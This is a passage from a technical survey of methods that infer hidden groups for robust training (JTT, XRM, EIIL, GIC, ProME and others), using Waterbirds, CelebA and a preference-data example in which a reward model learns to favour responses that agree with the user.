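Without these extra images, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Upweighting only the true conflict examples, identified by the real group labels, gave 75.9%. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed the result (86%). JTT's success on Waterbirds therefore came partly from correcting an imbalance between the labels, not only from finding images where the shortcut fails. Because of the extra images, the background still matches the label in about 61% of the weighted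 data even with a factor of 100, so the shortcut did not reverse.

Preference data usually don't have this imbalance, because developers can shuffle the order of the two responses. An error set of preference pairs could therefore be purer, but the safe range for λ would then be lower.

### Keeping the reference model biased

Stopping early limits how much the reference model learns, but it may already have learned part of the intended rule by then. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, change the reference model's loss so that it concentrates on the shortcut. If p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer, their generalized cross-entropy loss is

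GCE(p) = (1 − p^q)/q,

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. For larger q, the gradient from each example is p^q times the ordinary one. Examples that the model already gets right keep nearly all their influence, and those it gets wrong lose most of theirs.

For a reward model that scores only agreement, the best score for agreement under the ordinary loss was log 19, or 2.9, which gives agreeing responses a 95% chance of being preferred. Under the generalized loss, it is log 19/(1 − q). With q = 0.5, that is 5.9, and the probability rises to 99.7%. The model becomes more confident in the shortcut, and training pushes it less to learn about accuracy because the pairs where accuracy would help now have little weight in the loss.

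A second network trains at the same time, using the ordinary loss with a weight on each example. Writing CE_B for the biased network's ordinary loss on an example and CE_D for the second network's, the weight is

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D).

Nam and colleagues call this the relative difficulty of the example. It is close to 1 when the biased network's loss on the example is much higher than the second network's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Suppose the biased network has fully learned agreement with q = 0.5 and the second network is still at chance. Each conflict pair then has a weight of about 0.9 and each agreeing pair about 0.004, so the 50 conflict pairs carry more than 90% of the total weight. Like a large λ in JTT, this could push the second network towards disagreement.

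Nam and colleagues tested how much the special loss matters. In their dataset of coloured digits, each of the ten digits had its own colour in 99% of the training images. In the test sets, the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure, ordinary loss for the biased network | Learning from Failure, generalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
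| Objects, each paired with a type of image corruption | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |

Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the biased network was trained with the ordinary loss. On the coloured digits, an ordinary network eventually classified about half of the conflict images correctly, so its mistakes no longer separated colour from shape. The network trained with the generalized loss stayed close to random guessing on those images, which made it a better reference model despite its lower accuracy.

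Liu and colleagues found that Learning from Failure reached 78.0% on Waterbirds, well below JTT. They suspect that updating the method's two networks together makes training less stable.

### Training on the largest losses

Another option is to do without a reference model and train directly on whichever examples currently have the highest losses. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the training data. In one common form, the worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the n examples, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

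CVaR_α = max over w of Σ wᵢℓᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn).

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, also give an equivalent form that is easier to optimise:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }.

The best η is the loss threshold that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest, and examples below it have no influence. If every group makes up at least α of the data, CVaR is at least as large as the worst group's average loss. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low average loss for every group, including those nobody has identified.

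With α = 0.05, this works perfectly on the 1,000 pairs in theory. If a reward model gives any positive score to agreement, the 50 conflict pairs have the highest losses, and training can reduce them without teaching the model about accuracy only by lowering that score to zero. With α = 0.2, the worst 200 pairs include 150 where the accurate response agrees with the user, and the score for agreement that minimizes the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. A developer who overestimates the size of the hidden group therefore trains a model that still partly relies on the shortcut.

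On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO reached 75.9% worst-group accuracy, only about three points above ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land never made up more than about 10% of the high-loss images it trained on. At some points, those images included as few as 20% of all the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed error set contained nearly 90% of them.

Liu and colleagues then modified JTT to update its error set while training the final model. Updating it every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, and updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. One likely reason frequent updates do worse is that conflict examples leave the set, and lose their influence, as soon as the model improves on them. But Liu and colleagues say the advantage of a fixed set still needs a theoretical explanation.

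Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, keep the changing weights but restrict which examples can receive them. A second model, the adversary, sees each example's features and label and outputs a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

λ(x, y) = 1 + n f(x, y) / Σ f(xᵢ, yᵢ).

The main model is trained to minimise the weighted loss, and the adversary is trained to maximise it. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, so none drops out. The adversary in the experiments was linear, which makes it too simple to pick out individual examples, so it can only put weight on whole regions of the data. A hidden group that occupies such a region gains weight, while mislabelled examples scattered across the data mostly do not.

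This method requires the hidden group to be recognisable from the features and labels. On a census dataset where a linear model could identify a person's race with 90% accuracy, the method raised AUC for the smallest group from 0.875 to 0.942. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, the linear model identified race with only 61% accuracy, and the worst group's AUC fell slightly, from 0.674 to 0.658.

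A linear adversary also has trouble separating the Waterbirds examples where background and label conflict, because no linear function of the two is high for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water but low for the other two groups. Keeping the adversary simple to prevent it from fitting noise can therefore also prevent it from finding this split. For preference pairs, a linear adversary would need a feature recording whether the preferred response agrees with the user, but a developer who had that feature would already suspect the shortcut.

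### XRM

All these methods measure errors on examples that the model has trained on, so they lose their signal when the model memorises its training set. XRM, short for cross-risk minimization, relies instead on predictions for examples that a network has not trained on. Pezeshki and colleagues use two networks, which they call twins:

1. **Divide the data.** Assign each training example at random to one of the twins, with equal probability. The example is "held in" for that twin and "held out" for the other.
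2. **Train.** Update each twin on its own half of the data, using a loss that gives every class equal weight.
3. **Flip labels.** At every training step, let each twin predict the labels of the examples it has not trained on. If it predicts class ŷ with probability p, change the example's label to ŷ with probability (p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes.
4. **Assign environments.** When training has converged, put an example in the second environment if either twin gets its original label wrong, and in the first environment otherwise. In symbols, e(x, y) = 1 if ŷ_a(x) ≠ y or ŷ_b(x) ≠ y, and 0 if both are right.

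With two classes, the flip probability is 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence in its prediction. A twin with 50% confidence never flips the label, and one with 95% confidence flips it 90% of the time. The flip has no effect if the prediction already matches the current label.

Suppose the twins have begun to favour agreement in the preference example. On a conflict pair, the twin that has not trained on it confidently predicts that the agreeing response won, so XRM probably flips the label to match. The other twin then trains on one more pair that rewards agreement, becomes more confident, and causes more flips in the first twin's training data. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. Eventually, nearly all the conflict pairs have labels that support the shortcut, and training does little to teach either twin about accuracy. The final step has to use the original labels,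 because the twins' predictions would match the flipped ones.

The last step, called the cross-mistake formula, can also assign environments to a validation set, since neither twin has trained on it. A developer can then tune the final model on those inferred environments.

Pezeshki and colleagues also chose XRM's settings, such as the learning rate, without group labels. They tried ten combinations and kept the one with the largest share of flipped labels at the end of training, ignoring rare cases where the twins got every example of one class wrong. Each flip marks a confident mistake on an unseen example, so they take many flips as a sign that the twins rely on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the share of flips correlated closely with the worst-group accuracy of the classifier they trained afterwards, and quite different settings gave similar results.

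They then trained classifiers with group DRO, using either the groups people had marked or the ones XRM found. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 66.4% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 54.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Two-colour digits | Colour | 10.0% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
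| Digit above an item of clothing | The digit | 50.7% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Digit above a vehicle | The digit | 48.3% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

XRM performed about as well as the human groups on four of the five datasets. Its 1.6-point lead on Waterbirds is small compared with the gain of more than 20 points that both had over ordinary training. The exception was the two-colour digits, where the human environments were two sets of images in which colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time. A model could do well on both sets while still relying on colour. XRM put the images whose colour didn't match the label into a separate environment.

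These results also depend on group DRO, because XRM's groups did not fully replace the human labels when Pezeshki and colleagues tried two other training methods on Waterbirds. Reweighting the groups to equal size gave 82.0% with XRM's groups and 87.3% with the human ones. Discarding images to equalise the groups gave 77.7% and 87.1%.

Pezeshki and colleagues checked whether the twins relied on the shortcut in the digit-and-clothing images by removing the digit from each image and comparing the outputs. The twins' outputs depended almost entirely on the digit, while an ordinary network also used the clothing to some extent.

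XRM takes about as long as ordinary training. A run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes on one GPU, whereas Learning to Split, a method that searches for the split on which a model generalises worst, took about 20 hours on the same hardware. At that speed, a developer can try XRM on a dataset without knowing what to look for. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with no environment labels. Among the images that the twins classified correctly, most planes were against blue skies and most deer were on green landscapes. The misclassified planes and deer were less typical.

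### When the mistakes are not the conflict examples

The quality of the split depends on the reference model and the labels. The table shows what JTT would do with the 1,000 preference pairs in five cases, all with λ = 20. The last two columns give the share of the weighted data on which each rule matches the label.

| Reference model | Wrong labels | Error set | Correctly labelled conflict pairs in it | "Prefer agreement" | "Prefer accuracy" |
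|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows agreement | None | 50 | 50 | 49% | 100% |
| Follows agreement, but gets half the conflict pairs right | None | 25 | 25 | 64% | 100% |
| Follows agreement | 3% | 77 | 48.5 | 37% | 77% |
| Follows accuracy | 3% | 30 | 0 | 61% | 62% |
| Has memorised every label | 3% | 0 | 0 | 92% | 97% |

If the reference model memorises the training data, the error set is empty and JTT becomes ordinary training. When this happens, training errors disappear but errors on unseen examples remain. Stopping early prevents it, but the right stopping point varies a great deal. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues stopped after one epoch. Pezeshki and colleagues estimate that splitting Waterbirds by training errors gives 79% with exact stopping and 68% without it. XRM avoids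 the problem because a twin cannot memorise examples it was not trained on.

Using predictions on unseen examples does not help if the reference model has learned the intended rule. In the second row of the table, the reference model judges accuracy well enough to get 25 conflict pairs right, so JTT does not upweight them, and agreement still predicts 64% of the weighted labels. In the fourth row, the model follows accuracy completely. Its only mistakes are the 30 mislabelled pairs, and repeating them 20 times makes agreement almost as good a fit as accuracy. JTT therefore damages a dataset from which the model was already learning the right rule.

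The training loss gives some warning of this. When the shortcut was easier to learn than the intended rule, Nam and colleagues saw the loss on conflict examples rise at first and fall only after the loss on the other examples was close to zero. When the shortcut was harder to learn, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. A developer without group labels can't measure the two losses separately, but can check whether the loss on some small part of the data rises early in training while the loss on the rest falls. If this doesn't happen, the examples the model later gets wrong are less likely to be conflict examples.

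**Label noise.** Flipping 3% of the labels at random changes about 28.5 of the 950 agreeing pairs and 1.5 of the 50 conflict pairs. A reference model that follows agreement then disagrees with the labels on 28.5 agreeing pairs and 48.5 conflict pairs, so 63% of its 77 mistakes are true conflicts. That share falls to half at 5% noise and about a third at 10%, because there are many more agreeing pairs to mislabel.

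Upweighting makes this worse. Repeating the 77 pairs 20 times raises the share of wrong labels in the weighted data from 3% to 23%. If λ is above about 32, "prefer disagreement" matches more of the weighted labels than "prefer accuracy" does. At λ = 100, the best choice on Waterbirds, "prefer disagreement" would be the best-fitting rule.

Zhai and colleagues measured a similar effect in DRO. They trained small networks on COMPAS and found that CVaR DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and very unstable. They then repeatedly trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set barely affected ordinary training but badly hurt DRO. Heavy noise hurt Lahoti and colleagues' method less than it hurt DRO, but that method still got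 worse because it also has no way to separate correct labels from wrong ones.

DORO, Zhai and colleagues' remedy, discards the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The developer chooses the fraction to discard, which should be at least the true share of outliers. On COMPAS, this improved accuracy and made training more stable. It does not help with the 77 preference pairs, because a model that has learned only about agreement gives them all the same high loss. Discarding 30 removes about 19 true conflicts and 11 mislabelled pairs, which leaves the proportion of each unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that guarantees are hard to obtain for many methods that combine robustness to outliers with robustness to distribution shift, and proposes a formulation that covers both problems.

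XRM puts randomly mislabelled examples in the same environment as the conflicts, because a twin can't predict a random labelling mistake on an example it hasn't seen. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, uses almost the same signal to find mislabelled examples. The practical remedy is for someone who can judge accuracy to read the error set and separate the labelling mistakes from the conflicts, which the reference model can't do. Checking 77 pairs takes far less work than checking 1,000.

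A single error set may reveal only the stronger of two shortcuts. Suppose the preferred response agrees with the user in 950 of the 1,000 pairs and, independently, is the longer one in 900. A reference model that weighs the two cues by their reliability will follow agreement whenever they conflict, so its mistakes are the 50 pairs in which agreement fails. The preferred response is the longer one in 45 of those. After these pairs are upweighted by 20, agreement predicts 49% of the weighted labels but length still predicts 90%, so the final model no longer relies on agreement but may adopt length instead. A sign of this problem would be that another simple feature still predicts the label within the error set. Repeating the procedure might expose length next, although each round would also give mislabelled pairs more weight.

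XRM always produces two environments, however many shortcuts there are. Two were enough for good generalisation across styles on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. When Pezeshki and colleagues trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, accuracy on the hardest style was 77.3% with XRM's environments, 77.7% with the real styles as environments and 72.6% with ordinary training. In the run they examined, XRM's split matched the styles fairly well for houses but put every dog in the same environment. The experiment did not test whether XRM removes several separate shortcuts.

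### Weighting mistakes by uncertainty

An error set includes both examples the model nearly got right and examples it got wrong with confidence. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use the model's uncertainty to distinguish between them. They start from an ordinary trained network and change only its last layer, in two stages.

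In the first stage, the layer learns to output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of the K classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives αₖ = eₖ + 1, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class probabilities are. With S as the sum of the αₖ, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is

u = K/S.

A model with no evidence has u = 1, and u approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The loss for the labelled class y is −log(α_y/S) plus a penalty for assigning more evidence than necessary.

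The second stage retrains the layer on a separate calibration set, sampling the classes equally and penalising large changes to the layer. Each example the model got right has a weight of 1, and each one it got wrong has a weight of u.

Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting mistakes in proportion to their uncertainty. But u can never exceed 1, so by their formula a mistake never counts for more than a correct example. The formula reduces the weight of confident mistakes much more than that of uncertain ones. This could help with mislabelled examples if the model is confident that their labels are wrong. It could also do harm, because a model that strongly favours agreement makes confident mistakes on conflict pairs. With two possible answers and 18 units of evidence, u is 0.1, so each of those pairs would count for a tenth as much as an agreeing pair, whereas JTT would multiply their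 weight.

The reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was nevertheless high, at 92.2% compared with JTT's 86.7%. But the calibration set was half of the Waterbirds validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The background doesn't predict the kind of bird in such data, so retraining the last layer on this set would favour the birds over the background with almost any weights.

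CelebA is a better test because its validation set is as skewed as its training set, with men making up about 6% of the blond people. The method's worst-group accuracy there was 84.4%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training and 81.1% for JTT. On chest X-rays grouped by race and gender, it was 73.6%, compared with 22.0% for ordinary training and 60.4% for JTT. Some of these gains may come from sampling the classes equally, which improved the CelebA results in Ye and colleagues' ablation experiments. Ye and colleagues varied the class balancing and the penalties but did not compare the uncertainty weights with equal weights, so it is unknown how much the weights contribute.

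## Splitting the data by learned partitions and clusters

Some methods divide a dataset by searching for the split that scores highest on some criterion, and others by grouping similar examples. In principle, these methods don't have to rely on a reference model's mistakes, but some of them produce nearly the same split as an error set would.

### Searching for the worst split

EIIL, the method from Creager and colleagues, starts from a property that the intended rule should have. If a model's scores rest on that rule alone, examples with the same score should have the same mix of labels in every environment. EIIL looks for two environments in which a given reference model breaks this condition as badly as possible:

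1. **Fix a reference model.** Train a model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. **Assign examples softly.** Give each example i a probability qᵢ of belonging to environment 1, leaving 1 − qᵢ for environment 2. The probabilities start at random values.
3. **Maximise the penalty.** Adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent to make the following sum over the two environments as large as possible, where qᵢ(e) is example i's probability of belonging to environment e, Φ(xᵢ) is the reference model's score and the derivative is taken at w = 1:

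   Σₑ | d/dw (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) |

4. **Train on the result.** Draw each example's environment from its final probabilities, then train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM or group DRO.

The number w multiplies all of the reference model's scores, so the derivative measures how much larger or smaller scores would reduce an environment's loss. If the model suits both environments equally well, both derivatives are close to zero. IRM changes the model to lower this penalty, while EIIL changes the environments to raise it.

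The agreement-only reward model from the preference example gives agreeing responses a score of log 19, or about 2.9. The derivative is −0.15 on each agreeing pair, so a larger score would help there, and +2.8 on each conflict pair. These sum to zero over all 1,000 pairs because log 19 is the best score for the whole set. Two environments with the same mix of pairs therefore have no penalty. Putting the 950 agreeing pairs in one environment and the 50 conflict pairs in the other gives each environment a penalty of 0.14, or 0.28 in total. No split gives a larger total, because moving any pair to the other environment would make positive and negative derivatives cancel.

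Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the general result that, for a model that uses only a yes-or-no shortcut z, the worst split separates the examples where z matches the yes-or-no label y from the rest. The proof measures how much the expected label differs between the environments among examples with the same score. When z = 1, the label is always 1 in the environment where z and y match and always 0 in the other. The reverse holds when z = 0, so the difference is always 1, the highest possible value. If the developer instead split the pairs by website, and agreement predicted the label 99% of the time on one site and 91% on the other, the difference would be only 0.08.

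An inferred split can therefore be more informative than one that people supply. On the coloured digits, the supplied environments differ by only 0.1. IRM reached 65.5% test accuracy with them and 68.4% with EIIL's environments, although the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% and barely changed average accuracy. Group DRO with the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%.

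The reference model for Waterbirds had trained for only one epoch, and longer training made the final results worse. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks rely most on the background early in training. They tested the reference model's role by changing the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits, which determines whether an ordinary model learns colour or shape. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of labels were wrong. Below 10%, the ordinary model learned shape and EIIL failed. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every share of wrong labels.

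### Strong-looking splits that mean nothing

Creager and colleagues also describe a shortcut for the search. It sorts the examples into bins by the reference model's score, then puts each bin's examples with one label in the first environment and those with the other label in the second. This makes the environments differ as much as possible, but it uses the inputs only for the binning. Any dataset whose bins contain both labels therefore has a split with the maximum violation, even if its labels are random.

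This can be very misleading with preference pairs, for example. If the developers randomly ordered the two responses in each pair, both splits below violate the condition as much as possible within each bin.

| Split | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Violation within bins | Penalty without bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By which response won | 475 agreeing, 25 conflict | 475 agreeing, 25 conflict | 1 | 0 |
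| By whether the winner agrees with the user | 950 agreeing | 50 conflict | 1 | 0.28 |

Splitting by which response won only reproduces the shuffling, and training on that split would do nothing about agreement. EIIL's gradient penalty does distinguish these two splits, but when a model produces a single score, the penalty is largest if one environment contains all the mistakes. This is because the derivative is negative on every example the model gets right and positive on every example it gets wrong. EIIL's best split therefore separates JTT's error set from the other examples.

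Creager and colleagues tested their method on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with 269,038 in the training set. Their binning method kept separating the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, so they switched to splitting by errors directly. The slower gradient search gave no improvement.

A high penalty means only that the reference model makes confident mistakes. A reward model that judges accuracy but misjudges 50 random pairs, as confidently as the agreement-only model does, would also produce a penalty of 0.28. Better results after training don't prove that a split is meaningful either. The reference model that Creager and colleagues selected for CivilComments gave every comment the same label, so its mistakes were all the comments in the other class. Group DRO on those two classes still raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%.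 A more useful check is whether the examples in the smaller environment share a property that played no part in forming it.

Learning to Split (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) uses one network to divide the data into a training part and a test part, and a second network to learn from the training part. The first network is trained to make the second fail on the test part. It could do this by putting a whole class in the test part. To prevent such splits by label, the method penalises differences in label proportions between the two parts. It also penalises departures from a chosen size ratio. The method assumes that a network can recognise the hidden group from the input and label. In the preference data, a model that learned agreement from the 950 agreeing pairs would get all 50 conflict pairs wrong. But if the developer asked for a test part of 250 pairs, it would also have to include 200 agreeing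 pairs.

### Clustering by relation or by representation

Clustering methods need a definition of similarity but not a list of mistakes. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) groups examples by how their features relate to their labels. The paper illustrates the need for this with photographs of cats and dogs that also show a background and a photographer's signature. The background matches the animal 90% of the time in both of the recorded environments. The signature matches 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. A method that looks for stable features can reject the signature but not the background, because the recorded environments are too coarse to show that the background is unreliable.

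Finding better environments requires knowing which features are unstable, and finding the unstable features requires environments. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) deals with this by alternating between the two:

1. **Cluster.** Fit K functions that each predict the label from the features currently treated as unstable. Assign each example to the clusters in proportion to how well their functions predict its label. In the first round, treat every feature as unstable.
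2. **Select.** Use the clusters as environments and keep the features whose relation to the label is stable across them, with a penalty for keeping more features.
3. **Repeat.** Treat the remaining features as unstable and cluster again.

Suppose the data on the 1,000 pairs had two columns, one marking which response is accurate and the other marking which response agrees. In the first round, accuracy predicts every label, so a second cluster adds nothing, and the selection step keeps the accuracy column. In the second round, the clustering uses only the agreement column. The best two clusters are the 950 pairs in which the agreeing response is preferred and the 50 in which it is not.

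HRM works here because someone has supplied accuracy as a separate column. Liu, Hu and colleagues restrict the method to data in which the stable and unstable features are separate inputs, and they assume that the unstable features' relation to the label can change freely between environments. Raw text doesn't come with its stable and unstable features already separated.

GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) instead clusters an ordinary trained network's internal representations within each class and uses the clusters as groups for robust training, as Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. For this to work, the hidden groups must form separate clusters. Waterbirds on land, for example, should lie close together and apart from waterbirds on water, and the background should affect the representations more than species or lighting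 does.

Garg and colleagues list results that suggest this holds better for some data than for others. On digits in five colours, GEORGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.4%, while ordinary training scored zero. On CelebA, it reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training. One plausible reason is that colour dominates a simple image of a digit, while gender is one of many ways photographs of faces differ. Preference pairs might likewise cluster by the topic of the prompt, with the 50 conflict pairs spread across all the clusters.

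### Comparing the training set with a second dataset

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a comparison dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. Their method, GIC, trains a small classifier to guess the shortcut's value, ŝ, by minimising

H(y, ŝ) − γ KL(P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comp(y | ŝ)).

H is the cross-entropy on the training set, which is low when ŝ predicts the label well. KL measures how much the relation between ŝ and the label differs between the two datasets, and γ sets the weight of that difference. GIC therefore looks for a feature that predicts the training labels but whose relation to the label weakens or changes in the other dataset. The label and ŝ together define each example's group.

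To compare with the 1,000 training pairs, a developer might collect pairs in which the user is mistaken half the time. Agreement predicts 95% of the training labels and 50% of the comparison labels, which gives a KL of 0.49. Accuracy predicts every label in both sets, so its KL is zero. A classifier limited to one of the two would choose agreement whenever γ was above 0.4. The shortcut is harder to expose when the datasets are more alike. If users were mistaken in 10% of the comparison pairs, γ would have to be above about 12, whereas Han and Zou used 10 on their image datasets.

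GIC doesn't need comparison labels, since a variant of the objective compares the examples' representations instead. The proof for that variant assumes that each group looks the same in both datasets and only the proportions change. Other differences could mislead GIC. If annotators had labelled the comparison pairs carelessly, the relationship between accuracy and the labels would also seem to change, and GIC might mistake accuracy for the shortcut. ZIN has the same problem when its side information breaks the preserving condition. If the datasets have the same group proportions, the KL term contributes nothing, and GIC produces the same groups as an ordinary classifier. Han and Zou suggest that developers without a second dataset resample the training set according to a model's errors, but this makes GIC depend on those errors again.

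Han and Zou tested how useful the split was by running group DRO with three different sets of inferred groups. The table shows the worst-group accuracy for each.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model's predictions | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| EIIL | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| GIC | 80.2% | 82.1% |

Han and Zou used the validation sets as comparison data. In CelebA, that set has almost the same group proportions as the training set, which may be why GIC's lead over EIIL is so small there. With selective mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different groups, GIC improved to 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Han and Zou chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on validation data with true group labels, so these results relied on some group information.

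### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by altering the whole dataset, for example by weakening the link between colour and label in coloured digits, rather than by dividing the examples. The method learns how often to use each alteration while the model trains. On the coloured digits, this raised IRM's accuracy from 66.8% to 72.3%, about the same as IRM with environments chosen by hand. On rotated digits, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 94.2%, but IRM trained on only two angles, while the adaptive method trained on all of them, including those in the test.

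The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. With a large network, the adaptive version of group DRO reached 87.8%, compared with a published 86.0% for the standard version. With a smaller network, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% with or without the adaptive part. The developer also has to specify the possible alterations, and to specify one that weakens the link between agreement and the preferred response, they must already have identified that shortcut.

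Garg and colleagues build the split into the model as a tree. Training starts with one output for each class. Examples the model classifies correctly then move to an "easy" branch of their class, and the others move to a "hard" branch. Each branch gets its own output, and the process can repeat. When the trained model classifies a new image, the predicted branch gives the class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples. The split still comes from the model's errors, so it depends on the model learning the shortcut first.

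On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. A branch can capture most of the conflict examples and still consist mostly of other examples. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair captured 73% of blond men, while the easy branch kept 74% of blond women. If the same rates held in the training set, the hard branch would receive about 1,000 of the 1,387 blond men and could receive as many as 5,900 of the 22,880 blond women. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a large group can swamp a small one in this way.

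Garg and colleagues tuned the method without group labels, using the lowest accuracy among the groups the tree had formed. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On a digit task where the number 8 was rare, it was 93.7%, no better than the 93.9% from ordinary training. They tested the method on five datasets, all of images, and left language to future work.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the data using the model being trained instead of a separate reference model. After brief ordinary training, it averages the representations in each class to get a prototype. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. The half of the data with the lowest margins forms one environment, and the rest forms the other. Training then continues with penalties for differences between the two environments.

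Wang and colleagues prove that every conflict example falls in the low-margin half if the model has learned the shortcut and the noise is low enough. For the preference pairs, that half would contain the 50 conflict pairs and 450 agreeing ones, so agreement would still predict 90% of its labels. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training images are conflict examples, so they can make up at most 10% of either half. Wang and colleagues report that conflict examples made up 68% of the low-margin environment, but this figure appears to come from a sample of test images, where conflicts are much more common.

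At the end of training, Wang and colleagues refit the model's last layer on validation data with true group labels, weighting each group equally. They also use those labels to choose which saved version of the network to keep. The final worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, but the split seems to have contributed little to the Waterbirds result. They compared four variants on Waterbirds, including one that split by loss instead of margin and one without the penalties. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards, when the split by loss was slightly ahead. Refitting on balanced training data instead of validation data lowered the score from 92.5% to 73.8%.

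Each table cell gives two worst-group accuracies reported in the same paper, first for ordinary training and then for the method.

| Method | Reported by | Waterbirds | CelebA | Use of true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Creager and colleagues | 60.3% → 78.7% | – | Reused settings that earlier work had tuned on validation data |
| GEORGE | Garg and colleagues | 63.3% → 76.2% | 40.3% → 53.7% | None |
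| GIC with mixup | Han and Zou | 62.6% → 86.3% | 47.7% → 89.4% | Deciding when to stop |
| Adaptive discovery | Matymov and colleagues | 63.2% → 87.8% | – | Deciding when to stop |
| Classification tree | Garg and colleagues | 63.3% → 88.0% | 40.3% → 86.1% | None |
| ProME | Wang and colleagues | 74.9% → 93.1% | 46.9% → 89.3% | Refitting the last layer and choosing the model |

Small differences between rows mean little. Han and Zou list EIIL's Waterbirds score as 77.2%, while Garg and colleagues list it as 87.3%. That ten-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between the newer methods.

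### Choosing between mistakes and partitions

For a single shortcut that the reference model has clearly learned, an error set is usually enough. EIIL's best split is the same set, so searching for it adds little except another way of training on the result. Partitions have more to offer when there are several shortcuts. In the earlier example where the preferred response usually agrees with the user and is usually the longer one, there are four kinds of pair:

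| | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing response preferred | 855 | 95 |
| Disagreeing response preferred | 45 | 5 |

A model that follows agreement would make mistakes on the 50 pairs in the bottom row, but not on the 95 that expose length. Clustering the data into four groups could separate all four kinds of pair if the features recorded both agreement and length. Even then, five pairs are probably too few to form a recognisable cluster.

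EIIL rarely takes too much compute to be practical, because its search uses only the reference model's scores and one adjustable number per example. On Waterbirds, the whole procedure took 4.74 hours, compared with 4.72 for group DRO alone. Learning to Split took much longer on Waterbirds, at 20 hours, because it repeatedly trains models to evaluate its splits, and it would be hard to use with a large language model.

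The quality of the representations matters most when the reference model has memorised its training data. Its error set is then empty, and EIIL's search fails too, because every derivative has the same sign and so every split has the same penalty. Clustering can still work because it uses what the network represents, whether or not its predictions are right. But the shortcut has to be one of the main differences between examples in that representation. A developer can check this by writing a few dozen pairs of examples that differ only in whether the preferred response agrees with the user, then seeing whether the two versions fall into different clusters.

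## Training on the groups found, and tuning without group labels

Once a method has divided the data into groups, a developer can use them to change the loss, rebalance the examples, refit part of the network or penalise unstable features. These approaches differ in what they require of the groups and in how well they work when some examples are in the wrong group.

### Group DRO

Group DRO trains a model θ to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

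min over θ, max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y),

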